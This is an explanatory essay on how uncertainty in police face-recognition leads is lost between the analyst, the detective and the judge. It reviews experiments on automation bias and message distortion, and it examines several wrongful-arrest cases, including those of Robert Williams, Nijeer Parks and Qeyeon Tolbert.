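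Coulson would go through up to about 150 photos when the probe image was poor. A longer list is more likely to include the culprit, but it also includes more strangers whom the analyst could mistake for the culprit. If every stranger on a list had a 1 percent chance of looking like the right person, the chance of seeing at least one such face would be about 10 percent for an analyst who looked at 10 strangers and 78 percent for one who looked at 150. The real rise would be slower, because faces further down the list look less like the probe image. But the poor image that leads an analyst to keep looking also makes wrong faces harder to reject.

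The newest of these experiments covers the high-scoring mistakes that remain when a system uses a strict threshold. For *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of strangers whom four commercial algorithms had wrongly scored as matches. They sorted the pairs into three bands. The least strict band held mistakes made at thresholds that wrongly match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, and the strictest held mistakes made at thresholds that wrongly match between one in 100,000 and one in a million. Each of 801 untrained volunteers judged nine of these pairs, mixed with three pairs that did show the same person, without being told what the algorithm had decided.

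The volunteers caught some of the mistakes, but fewer in the stricter bands, and how well they did also depended on the algorithm. The experiment used good, passport-style photos and only 39 different pairs, so a few unusual faces could account for part of the difference between algorithms. The researchers had also chosen the highest-scoring pairs in each band, which made the test harder than everyday work.

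A strict threshold can still be the better choice because it produces fewer false matches. Suppose that a loose threshold produces 100 false matches and reviewers catch 70 of them, while a threshold ten times as strict produces ten and reviewers catch four. The number of wrong names that get through falls from 30 to six, but each false match at the strict threshold has a 60 percent chance of fooling the reviewer, compared with 30 percent at the loose one. So when a detective receives a wrong name with a high score, the face will probably look right. If the "93% match" in Jacksonville Beach was a high score on its scale, it is not surprising that Scott O'Connell was, by Robert Dillon's account, "convinced" when he looked at the two pictures.

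### Knowing the answer before looking

All of these experiments concern the analyst's choice from the software's list. A detective usually sees the faces later, with one photo next to the probe image and a report that the software or a colleague has already connected them. Heck in Fargo, Tapia in Woodbridge and Bartholomew in Jefferson Parish all made this kind of comparison and treated it as a check on the lead.

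In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured how advance knowledge affects face comparison. They gave paper booklets to 376 paid volunteers in Maryland and discarded the answers of 33 who failed an easy check with celebrity faces. The other 343 judged 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of which showed the same person, on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain these are different people" to "absolutely certain this is the same person".

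One group saw only the faces. The others saw a label on each page, either "same person" on a green background or "different people" on an orange one. Some of them read in the booklet that the labels came from a computer, and others read that they came from a human. Each pair of faces had one label in half of the booklets and the opposite label in the other half, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

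| Label on the page | Same-person pairs that volunteers judged the same | Different-person pairs that volunteers judged the same | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell things apart from how readily they say yes. If H is the share of same-person pairs that people call the same, and F is the share of different-person pairs that they wrongly call the same, then

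d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means that people distinguish matches from lookalikes better. A higher c means that they demand more resemblance before they say "same person".

The labels made no reliable difference to d′, which measures how well the volunteers told faces apart, so they had not distracted the volunteers from the faces. They did shift c, which measures how much resemblance the volunteers needed to call two faces the same person. Volunteers who read "same person" needed less. Near the middle of the scale, the shift was large enough to change "I am not sure" to "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". The average shift over all answers was smaller, about 0.4 of a step.

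The table also gives a rough idea of how strongly a detective's agreement supports a lead. Volunteers who saw no label said "same" 3.7 times as often for true matches as for false ones (70 divided by 19). For those who had read "same person", the ratio was 2.9. If a lead starts with an even chance of being right, agreement from someone who hadn't seen the label would raise that chance to 79 percent, and agreement from someone who had would raise it to 74 percent. The label weakens the evidence only slightly. The larger problem is that a resemblance between two unfamiliar faces is weak evidence even when the person judging it has no prior information. It is probably weaker than either figure suggests when software has picked a lookalike out of millions of faces.

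Lawyers and researchers often attribute such errors to automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's answer. The ACLU lawyers in the Cleveland case warn that it leads analysts to substitute the software's ranking for their own judgment. But Howard and colleagues found that people can be swayed just as much by another person. Beforehand, 18 percent of people asked whether they trusted other humans to identify a person said they did not, compared with 8 percent of those asked about computers, yet labels from a human moved the volunteers' answers just as far as labels from a computer. The police in Maryland who heard that somebody had "recognized" Kimberlee Williams may therefore have been as easily influenced as officers who knew the name came from software.

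Earlier work suggests that telling people to disregard the answer may not be enough. In 2018, Fysh and Bindemann put labels from an invented algorithm beside pairs of faces. The labels were right 60 percent of the time, wrong 20 percent of the time, and otherwise read "unresolved". *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that participants did better with a correct label and worse with a wrong one, even though the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. This is some evidence about the disclaimer printed on a lead report, which also gives the reader an answer and asks him not to rely on it. But the disclaimer also asks the detective to find other evidence, and the participants had only the faces to look at.

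Haste strengthens the influence, as the title of that last paper indicates, and so does a partly hidden face. Both are common in police work. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, repeated the label experiment with masked faces and found that people relied more on the algorithm. The thief in the Shinola video wore a cap and was in the dark, so a detective comparing him with Robert Williams had little basis for doubting the state police. Caps and shadows also leave less of the face to compare, though nobody has tested them in this way.

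People still tend to match faces better with an algorithm's help than without it. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found this improvement, but their participants never did as well as the software alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions. They also often failed to correct its mistakes, even on pairs that about nine in ten people judge correctly. A police policy that relies on a human to catch the software's errors therefore depends on people doing something they did badly in this experiment.

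### Scores and background facts

If a bare verdict sways people, a department might prefer to pass on the score, which contains more information. One experiment supports doing so. *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) reports a test of people in London using face pairs, only 10 percent of which showed different people. Some participants saw the similarity score from a highly accurate system, and others saw only its decision. Both groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the decision were more inclined to say "match" and overconfident about difficult pairs.

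In that test, though, the software was always right, and its scores were based on the faces on the screen. Stewart and Kukucka tested the effect of meaningless scores. They recruited 156 American adults online to play a face examiner in two simulated police searches, then excluded seven who had guessed the study's purpose, leaving 149. Each search had a real surveillance image of a crime suspect and three candidates. Stewart and Kukucka had found the candidates by searching the internet for lookalikes, so all were presumably innocent.

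In one search, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. In the other, they randomly described one man as having convictions for similar crimes, one as having served in the Coast Guard and one as having already been in prison when the crime took place. Participants rated how much each man looked like the suspect and then named the culprit or chose "none of them".

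| What participants read beside the face | Average similarity rating, from 1 to 7 | Share of all choices, among people who chose someone |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores changed how alike the faces looked to people, but they had no clear effect on whom people chose. Stewart and Kukucka present both searches as evidence that bias impedes identification, which overstates what they found about scores. They had expected the man with the score of 98 to attract the most choices, and he did, but by so little that chance could easily explain it. All three scores were high, however, and some participants may have considered them all good enough, whereas a score of 40 might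 have put people off.

The result for similarity ratings is more relevant to a detective than the result for choices. An analyst has to choose among several people, but O'Connell had one name and one score, and had to decide only whether the two faces were alike enough. A randomly assigned score of 98 made a stranger look more like the suspect than a randomly assigned 84 did. This suggests that a high score can affect the comparison meant to check it.

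Criminal records affected choices more than scores did. Of the participants who picked someone, more than half picked the man with the convictions, although the researchers had assigned these to a face at random. This supports Clare Garvie's worry that analysts who see arrest records beside the photos end up matching the record to the crime. It also means that searching a booking photo database introduces a bias before anyone looks at a score, since everyone in it has been arrested. The comparison between the two searches is less reliable, because the candidates with scores were all white and those with background facts were all Black. Most participants were white, and people find faces of another race harder to tell apart, so they may have relied more on the written facts.

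The most worrying result in the table is that 22 of the 84 people who chose someone chose the man who was in prison at the time of the robbery and could not have committed it. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word for prison but overlooked the date. An officer who skims a lead report could make a similar mistake, noticing the name and that the system produced it but missing the line that casts doubt on the match. At the end, the researchers asked participants which of six statements about what they had seen were true. Only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors.

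These participants were paid about $2.65 each and had no stake in the outcome, and a detective with an open case would probably read more carefully. But they were not much less trained than many real users. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2023 count by the US Government Accountability Office of nearly 60,000 searches by untrained staff at seven federal agencies. Every candidate in their experiment was innocent, so it could not measure how often the background facts would have steered people away from a guilty man. Mistakes were common, with 74 percent of participants accusing somebody in the first search and 57 percent in the second, although the candidates did not look much like the suspects.

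Such influences can affect experts too. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which Dror and colleagues shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. The order of Coulson's list could have affected her in the same way, even though she ignored the scores.

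Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding the scores and shuffling the list, or at least showing the scores only after the examiner has recorded a decision. They also want a second examiner to check the result without knowing what the first one decided. Michigan's peer reviewer saw the finished lead report on Williams, so she knew whom Coulson had chosen. The recommendations follow from the findings, but the experiment did not test whether any of them reduces errors. A score hidden from the analyst can still be kept in the file, where a defense lawyer might want it.

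### Passing a message along

The experiments on labels and scores apply to the step from analyst to detective, when the detective looks at the faces. When the lead then passes to another agency or a judge, the receiver usually has only words. Since Frederic Bartlett's experiments more than 80 years ago, psychologists have studied how words change in retelling by having one person tell a second, who tells a third, and so on.

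Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, applied this method to information about a danger. The first person in each chain read press articles on the benefits and harms of triclosan, a common antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed, then discussed it with the second person, who discussed it with the third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers recorded every conversation in the 15 chains and divided the content into 61 pieces of information.

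Most of the pieces of information disappeared. In the researchers' example chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces, 13 reached the second conversation, and only three reached the last, all three distorted. People in the chain added seven new pieces, two of which survived to the end. Across all the chains, the losses were heaviest in the first two retellings. After that, each piece had about a 20 percent chance of being lost at each step. Police leads rarely change hands more than three or four times, so they go through the part of the chain where people lose the most.

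The speaker's attitude lasted better than the facts did. Listeners moved about 45 percent of the way from their own opinion of the risk to the one the message conveyed, then passed on a version that suited their new opinion. Someone who ended up worried about triclosan tended to keep the alarming statements and drop the reassuring ones. This is a laboratory counterpart of what organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon called uncertainty absorption, in which people pass on a conclusion without the evidence behind it.

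In the experiment, statements warning of danger from triclosan lasted longer in retelling, on average, than reassuring ones. In a face search lead, the alarming statement is that this man may be the robber, and the reassuring one is the caveat that the match is uncertain. Retelling could therefore preserve the accusation and lose the doubt. This is only an analogy, since nobody in the experiment was passing on a suspect's name.

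A bigger difference is that participants in the chain experiment spoke from memory, whereas Bussa in Detroit and Legg in Cleveland had the warnings in their files when they wrote to a judge, and Legg was under oath. Forgetting therefore cannot be the main reason they left the warnings out. The experiment applies better to leads passed on by phone, in conversation or in short messages between departments, where the receiver has no document to go back to.

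*Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) separates deliberate misinformation from ordinary word of mouth, in which people change messages even with the best intentions. When a lawsuit alleges that an officer misled a judge on purpose, the distortion may therefore have been unintentional, though the paper does not show that any particular officer was innocent.

*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) comes closer to the problem of "likely match". It uses human ratings to compare statements in research papers with the versions in news stories and tweets. The most frequent distortion turned a "somewhat certain" finding into a certain one. The fusion center's "likely match for Qeyeon Tolbert" changed in the same way when it became "an identification" in Legg's affidavit. But because the study compares existing texts, it cannot show why the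 certainty changed. A journalist writing a headline and a detective seeking a warrant may drop "likely" for different reasons.

### What nobody in these experiments had to write

None of these studies gave working detectives a real lead report and measured what they wrote next. The participants were students, paid volunteers, passport staff and face examiners, and almost all of them answered on a scale or picked a face. The closest to a police sample was in a 2019 experiment by van den Eeden and colleagues, cited by Stewart and Kukucka, where biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators at a mock scene as much as it affected students. That makes it less likely that experience protects detectives from bias, but the experiment did not test how they describe a face search.

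The studies also did not measure how a reader understands "possible match", "likely match" or "investigative lead", or whether a disclaimer in capital letters changes what the reader does. The evidence on these questions is indirect. Some participants chose a man who was in prison, which suggests that people miss qualifying facts. Others followed labels against instructions, which suggests that a warning may come too late once the reader has seen the answer. Stewart and Kukucka also cite research showing that people tend to see forensic comparisons as practically infallible. A judge who believes this might treat a match as certain even when an officer's wording left it open.

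Researchers could directly test how lead reports affect affidavits by giving detectives the same invented case file with different lead reports. One version would have a name and the standard disclaimer. Another would add how many faces the software returned, where the named person ranked and how clear the probe image was. A third could give the reason for doubt in a sentence next to the name. Each detective would then write the paragraph of the affidavit that explains how police got the name, and the researchers would count how many wrote "identified" and how many mentioned face search. If the true rates on either measure were 60 percent with one version and 40 percent with another, about 95 detectives per version would usually be enough to detect the difference.

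Detectives who know researchers will read their affidavits would probably write them more carefully than usual. A busy fusion center, such as the one that serves Cleveland, could avoid this by varying the wording of its real lead reports and collecting the affidavits afterward.

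## Where the warning was lost in each case, and why

No experiment has followed a caveat from a candidate list to a judge, so the best evidence of where caveats disappear comes from the cases. The table lists nine leads in rough date order. "Unknown" means the point is unclear from the public record.

| Lead | Software returned | Analyst wrote | Next officer wrote | Judge read | Where the doubt disappeared |
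|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodbridge (Parks) | One candidate, with a score of 594 out of 1,000 | "Possible hit", later "high number hit" | "A high profile comparison" | "The suspect was identified as Nijeer Parks" | Partly in the analyst's second email, fully in the detective's affidavit |
| Detroit (Robert Williams) | 243 photos from one algorithm, with Williams ninth. 243 from another, without him. None from the FBI | "An investigative lead only" | "A hit for suspect" Williams | The same sentence. Unknown whether the lead report came with it | The detective's warrant request |
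| Maryland (Kimberlee Williams) | Unknown | Unknown | A bank investigator told one county about the software and told two others that someone had "recognized" her | No mention of face search, according to the ACLU | Unknown. The source disappeared in the bank investigator's later messages |
| Saint Paul (Archambault) | 20 booking photos | A "potential lead" | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown whether it did |
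| Jefferson Parish (Reid) | Unknown | Unknown | "A credible source" had named Reid | The same words | In the detective's affidavit, if not before |
| Baton Rouge (Reid) | No search of its own | Jefferson Parish passed on its identification | Adopted the identification | Nothing on how Jefferson Parish had made it | Before the name arrived |
| Jacksonville Beach (Dillon) | A list, according to his lawyers. Length and rank unknown | Unknown | "93% match on facial features" | The same words, and that a sergeant had "identified" him | Unknown. Either the sergeant's email or the officer's notes |
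| Cleveland (Tolbert) | At least eight photos, of more than one person | "Likely match" | "An identification" | The same words, with no mention of face search | The detective's affidavit |
| Fargo (Lipps) | A social media photo of Lipps. Other results unknown | Unknown. West Fargo's chief says "potential suspect" | That software had matched the woman on the bank video, by one press account | Disputed | Probably on arrival in Fargo |

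Only the Woodbridge, Detroit and Cleveland rows include both the analyst's words and the detective's sworn statement. In all three, the analyst expressed some doubt but the detective expressed none in the warrant application. Warrant applications are therefore the best-documented place where doubt disappears, though the evidence comes from only three cases. In most of the other rows, nobody outside the agencies has seen the analyst's message, so the doubt may have disappeared earlier, or the analyst may never have expressed any.

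The change of wording can affect whether police have probable cause. The ACLU lawyers in the Cleveland case quote a federal court in New York, which wrote in 2012 that an unequivocal identification is generally enough for probable cause, while a tentative one may not be. A detective who changes "likely match" to "identification" may therefore turn a lead that could not support a warrant into one that could.

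### Conclusions passed on without the evidence

*Organizations* (March and Simon 1993, first published in 1958) describes uncertainty absorption, which happens in any large workplace when people pass on a conclusion without the evidence. The recipient can't check the reasoning and has to decide how far to trust the sender. Nobody needs to be careless or dishonest for this to happen. Detectives would have little time for other work if they received all 243 photos with every lead.

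This describes the handoff from analyst to detective well. Coulson narrowed two lists to one man, and the Cleveland fusion center narrowed at least eight photos to one name. The clearest example is Baton Rouge, where police received an identification and, according to their spokesperson, did not know how Jefferson Parish had made it.

This explanation works less well for the warrant applications. Bussa and Legg both had the warnings in their files, so no earlier sender had withheld the doubt from them. A person can also leave out the evidence without making the conclusion sound more certain. The analyst in the Saint Paul case, Nicole Hughes, did not keep her search results, but she gave the police Archambault's name only as a potential lead, according to the judge's findings.

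The Jacksonville Beach case counts against this explanation in a different way. The 93 in the evidence reached the judge intact, but the doubt was still lost because the number looked like a probability.

Warrant law is meant to stop officers from giving judges conclusions without the facts behind them, as they routinely do with colleagues. In *Franks*, the Supreme Court required an affidavit to give the "particular facts and circumstances" behind probable cause, so that the judge can evaluate them independently. In *Castagnola*, the Ohio Supreme Court objected that the detective had "usurped the inference-drawing function of the magistrate". Some detectives probably don't notice that they need to write differently for a judge than for colleagues, though nobody has tested this.

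A case from the St. Louis area shows that a match's uncertainty can disappear even when no analyst passes the lead to a detective. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) describes how Matthew Shute, a county transit detective, ran the search himself after two men beat a security guard on a train platform. A hood and a surgical mask covered much of the face in his probe image. The software returned several people. Under local policy, such results were "nonscientific" and officers were not to make them the sole basis for any decision.

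Police then showed six photos to the guard, Michael Feldman, who had a brain injury from the attack and kept saying he remembered very little. He put the photo of Christopher Gatlin, one of the men from the search, on the discard pile and pointed to someone else. After a detective encouraged him to picture the men in stocking caps, he chose Gatlin.

Police wrote in the complaint that Gatlin "has been identified", without saying how. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on release, and prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2024. Shute, who had seen the whole list, answered "I do not" when Gatlin's lawyer asked him in court whether he considered his method a reliable way to identify a suspect.

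### Trust in the software

If officers drop the doubt about a match because they trust the software too much, we would expect them to name the software in their paperwork and treat its answer as settled, as several did. Bussa made "facial recognition" the subject of his sentence about the hit, and O'Connell quoted the percentage. The Washington Post found one report in which police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match" and another in which they wrote that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified a suspected thief.

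The clearest example is an Indiana case in the ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*, in which a detective told a judge of having "utilized the Clearview AI software to positively identify the female suspect". The ACLU says that the warrant rested on this alone and that nobody checked further. The usual warning says that a result is not a positive identification, so the detective had sworn to the opposite. The Indiana State Police gives its officers such a warning, though this detective may have worked elsewhere.

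This explanation fits Legg and Bartholomew less well. An officer who considers face search authoritative has a good reason to mention it, but both left it out. They may have trusted the software themselves but expected a judge to be more skeptical, though this is a guess.

The Maryland case is better evidence against the explanation. Police in two of the three counties did not know that software was involved, and they accepted Kimberlee Williams's name as readily as police in the third, who did know. The volunteers in the label experiment were also swayed as much by a human's answer as by a computer's. Officers seem to trust whoever or whatever supplied the name, whether it was a person or software.

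The St. Louis lineup could fit either account. The Post treats it as an example of police confidence in software shaping an investigation. Judge Brian May, who threw out the identification, thought the detective had been "over zealous" to solve the crime. An officer under pressure to close a case may accept a name from any source, whatever he thinks of the software.

### Concealment

Bussa, O'Connell, Tapia and the Indiana detective all told the court about the face search but not how uncertain its result was. Legg, Bartholomew and, according to Yu and Wessler, the Maryland police left out both the search and the uncertainty. Hiding the search therefore cannot be the general reason the uncertainty disappears, and a rule that only required officers to mention face search would have done little for Williams in Detroit.

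Jefferson Parish is the case that best fits deliberate concealment. Bartholomew attributed names to "a credible source" in three affidavits over two days, so the phrase was not a slip. His office had also signed a contract with Clearview acknowledging that officers "must conduct further research in order to verify identities". But he could have been repeating his office's long-standing stock phrase for informants, without thinking about what it would suggest to a judge.

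The broadest evidence of nondisclosure is an October 2024 Washington Post review, which the ACLU lawyers cite in the Cleveland case. It drew on arrest reports from more than 1,000 investigations in 15 states and interviews with people whom police had arrested, and found that the authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the face search software.

The review shows that leaving out face search is ordinary practice, but it covers only what defendants learned, and judges may have been told more or less. It also can't show why officers left it out. The Post reported three months later that only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure. An officer who has never seen a colleague mention face search in a report may leave it out from habit. But a habit can start as a deliberate choice, like the one facing the officer in Springfield, Illinois, who asked whether to "keep it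 vague."

Lawsuits might have established what some of these officers intended, but the Detroit and Jefferson Parish cases were settled before that happened. Woodbridge also settled with Parks in 2024 for $300,000, without admitting wrongdoing.

### Rules that tell officers what to do but not what to say

Forms, training and secrecy rules partly explain why the warning was lost in at least four cases. Tapia saw the warning on a request form but, as far as his emails show, not on the result. Jacksonville Beach kept its warning in a written order. Fargo had no policy and no training of its own. In Cleveland, Clearview's disclaimer discouraged police from putting search results in a court filing.

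The Detroit case counts against this explanation, because the warning was on Bussa's lead report and no form or secrecy rule kept him from adding "possible" to his warrant request.

But nearly all the warnings tell detectives what they may not do with a lead, and don't tell them to pass the warning on. The International Association of Chiefs of Police, for example, calls a result "a strong clue, and nothing more" and says officers must corroborate it. An officer who believes he has corroborated it may see no reason to mention that it was once only a clue.

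That seems to have happened often. In seven of the nine leads in the table, police made some check of the suspect's face. Bussa and the Jacksonville Beach police used photo lineups, and the others compared pictures themselves. Officers who used the word "identified" may therefore have been honestly reporting what they had come to believe. But every one of these checks tested resemblance, which the software had already selected for.

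Yu and Wessler say that lineups tainted in this way contributed to at least seven of the 14 wrongful arrests they know of. A check can also go wrong when the witness knows the suspect. Maryland transit police arrested Alonzo Sawyer in 2022, and the Post reports that police pressured his probation officer into confirming that Sawyer was the attacker. The probation officer later apologized and retracted the identification.

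Uncertainty absorption and weak rules together explain more of the cases in the table than concealment or trust in software does. The analyst sends a conclusion without the candidate list. The detective does a weak check that the rules appear to allow, then sends the judge a firmer conclusion without mentioning the check's weaknesses. Baton Rouge doesn't fit this account well, because Stafford apparently did not check the name at all. The Indiana affidavit doesn't either, if the ACLU is right that no one checked.

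Two newer rules address the weak check. Detroit no longer lets officers ask for an arrest warrant based only on a face search lead and a photo lineup, and Yu and Wessler report that Indiana has a similar protection in state law. An officer could satisfy such a rule by adding phone records, for example, and still tell the judge that the face search identified the suspect.

### Departments that skipped the check

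For a January 2025 review of what police did after a face search, The Post identified 75 departments that used the technology. Forty of them shared records of cases in which it led to arrests. The records from 17 departments were too thin to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

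Fifteen of 23 departments is 65 percent. If none of the 17 departments with thin records had made such an arrest, the share would fall to 38 percent of all 40, and if all 17 had, it would rise to 80 percent. These percentages count departments, so one that skipped the check once in 200 arrests counts the same as one that skipped it every time. The review therefore cannot show what share of leads went unchecked.

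Police who skip a check may still have the right person. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested people in four cases without independent corroboration, according to the Post. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending. Louis Kelly, the local prosecutor, defended the police, saying that "we have to allow officers to use common sense and available methods".

A federal judge has since taken a less generous view of another Florence arrest. Police jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent check that he showed he could not have presented. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the judge let *Osorio v. Kilmer* go ahead because there was "good reason" to think that no warrant would have been issued if the detective had "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion.

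Police generally say that they check their leads. A spokeswoman for the St. Louis County police told the Post that it trains officers to find "independent, corroborative evidence" and requires a supervisor to review cases in which face search helps lead to an arrest. The Michigan State Police said it relies on investigators to corroborate every lead it sends. Some departments denied making arrests on a match alone but would not provide documents.

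Most leads may well get some kind of check, and the Post's figures don't rule that out. Some checks are very good. Federal investigators used face search after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, but they also collected phone location data and social media posts, and the investigation led to more than 1,200 convictions. But police often count a lineup or a second look at the photos as a check, and the Post did not count either as independent evidence. Police had checked the leads on Robert Williams, Dillon and Gatlin too, in this looser sense.

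### The leads nobody hears about

The known cases are a poor sample of all leads. Most became public because police arrested an innocent person who could prove their innocence, found out about the face search, and had a lawyer or reporter to pursue the case. Tolbert and Archambault are exceptions because their lawyers challenged the evidence while the men were facing charges. If a detective reads the warning, checks an alibi and drops the lead, there is no lawsuit and usually nothing to report.

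The number of known wrongful arrests depends on who counts and when. In 2024 the ACLU knew of at least seven. The Post counted at least eight in January 2025, and Yu and Wessler counted at least 14 in April 2026. Yu and Wessler's list omits Jason Vernau, whom the Post includes. Miami police arrested him in 2024 after face search correctly identified him in a bank's video, but the bank had sent them footage of the wrong customer.

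Some cases also join the list years after the arrest. Police detained Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case was added almost five years later. A low figure for recent years may mean only that cases from those years are not public yet.

An invented example shows how this affects the table. Suppose a state's analysts send out 1,000 leads, and 400 of them name the wrong person. The warning survives in 900 leads, including 360 of the wrong ones, and police arrest four of those 360 people. The warning is lost in the other 100 leads, including 40 wrong ones, and police arrest 12 of those 40 people. Anyone who studied the 16 wrongful arrests would find a lost warning in three-quarters of them, although only one lead in ten had lost it.

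The 16 known cases can show how a warning gets lost, but not how often that happens or how many arrests the warning would have prevented. Their files would look the same if three-quarters of all leads lost the warning and losing it made no difference to whom police arrested. This weakens the ACLU's argument in its 2024 essay that boilerplate warnings are ineffective and that cities should ban face search instead. The warnings failed in the cases the essay describes, but nobody has counted the leads that would show whether they worked in others. The ACLU says it doesn't know why they failed, and it lists several possible reasons, including poor training and pressure to close cases.

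Research from other fields can't fill the gap. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of research on the kind of software behind chatbots, found clearer evidence on how individual users respond to stated uncertainty than on what institutions do with it.

West Fargo may be the best public example of a department that kept treating a face search lead as uncertain. It did not seek charges against Lipps, and the public knows this only because the neighboring department did.
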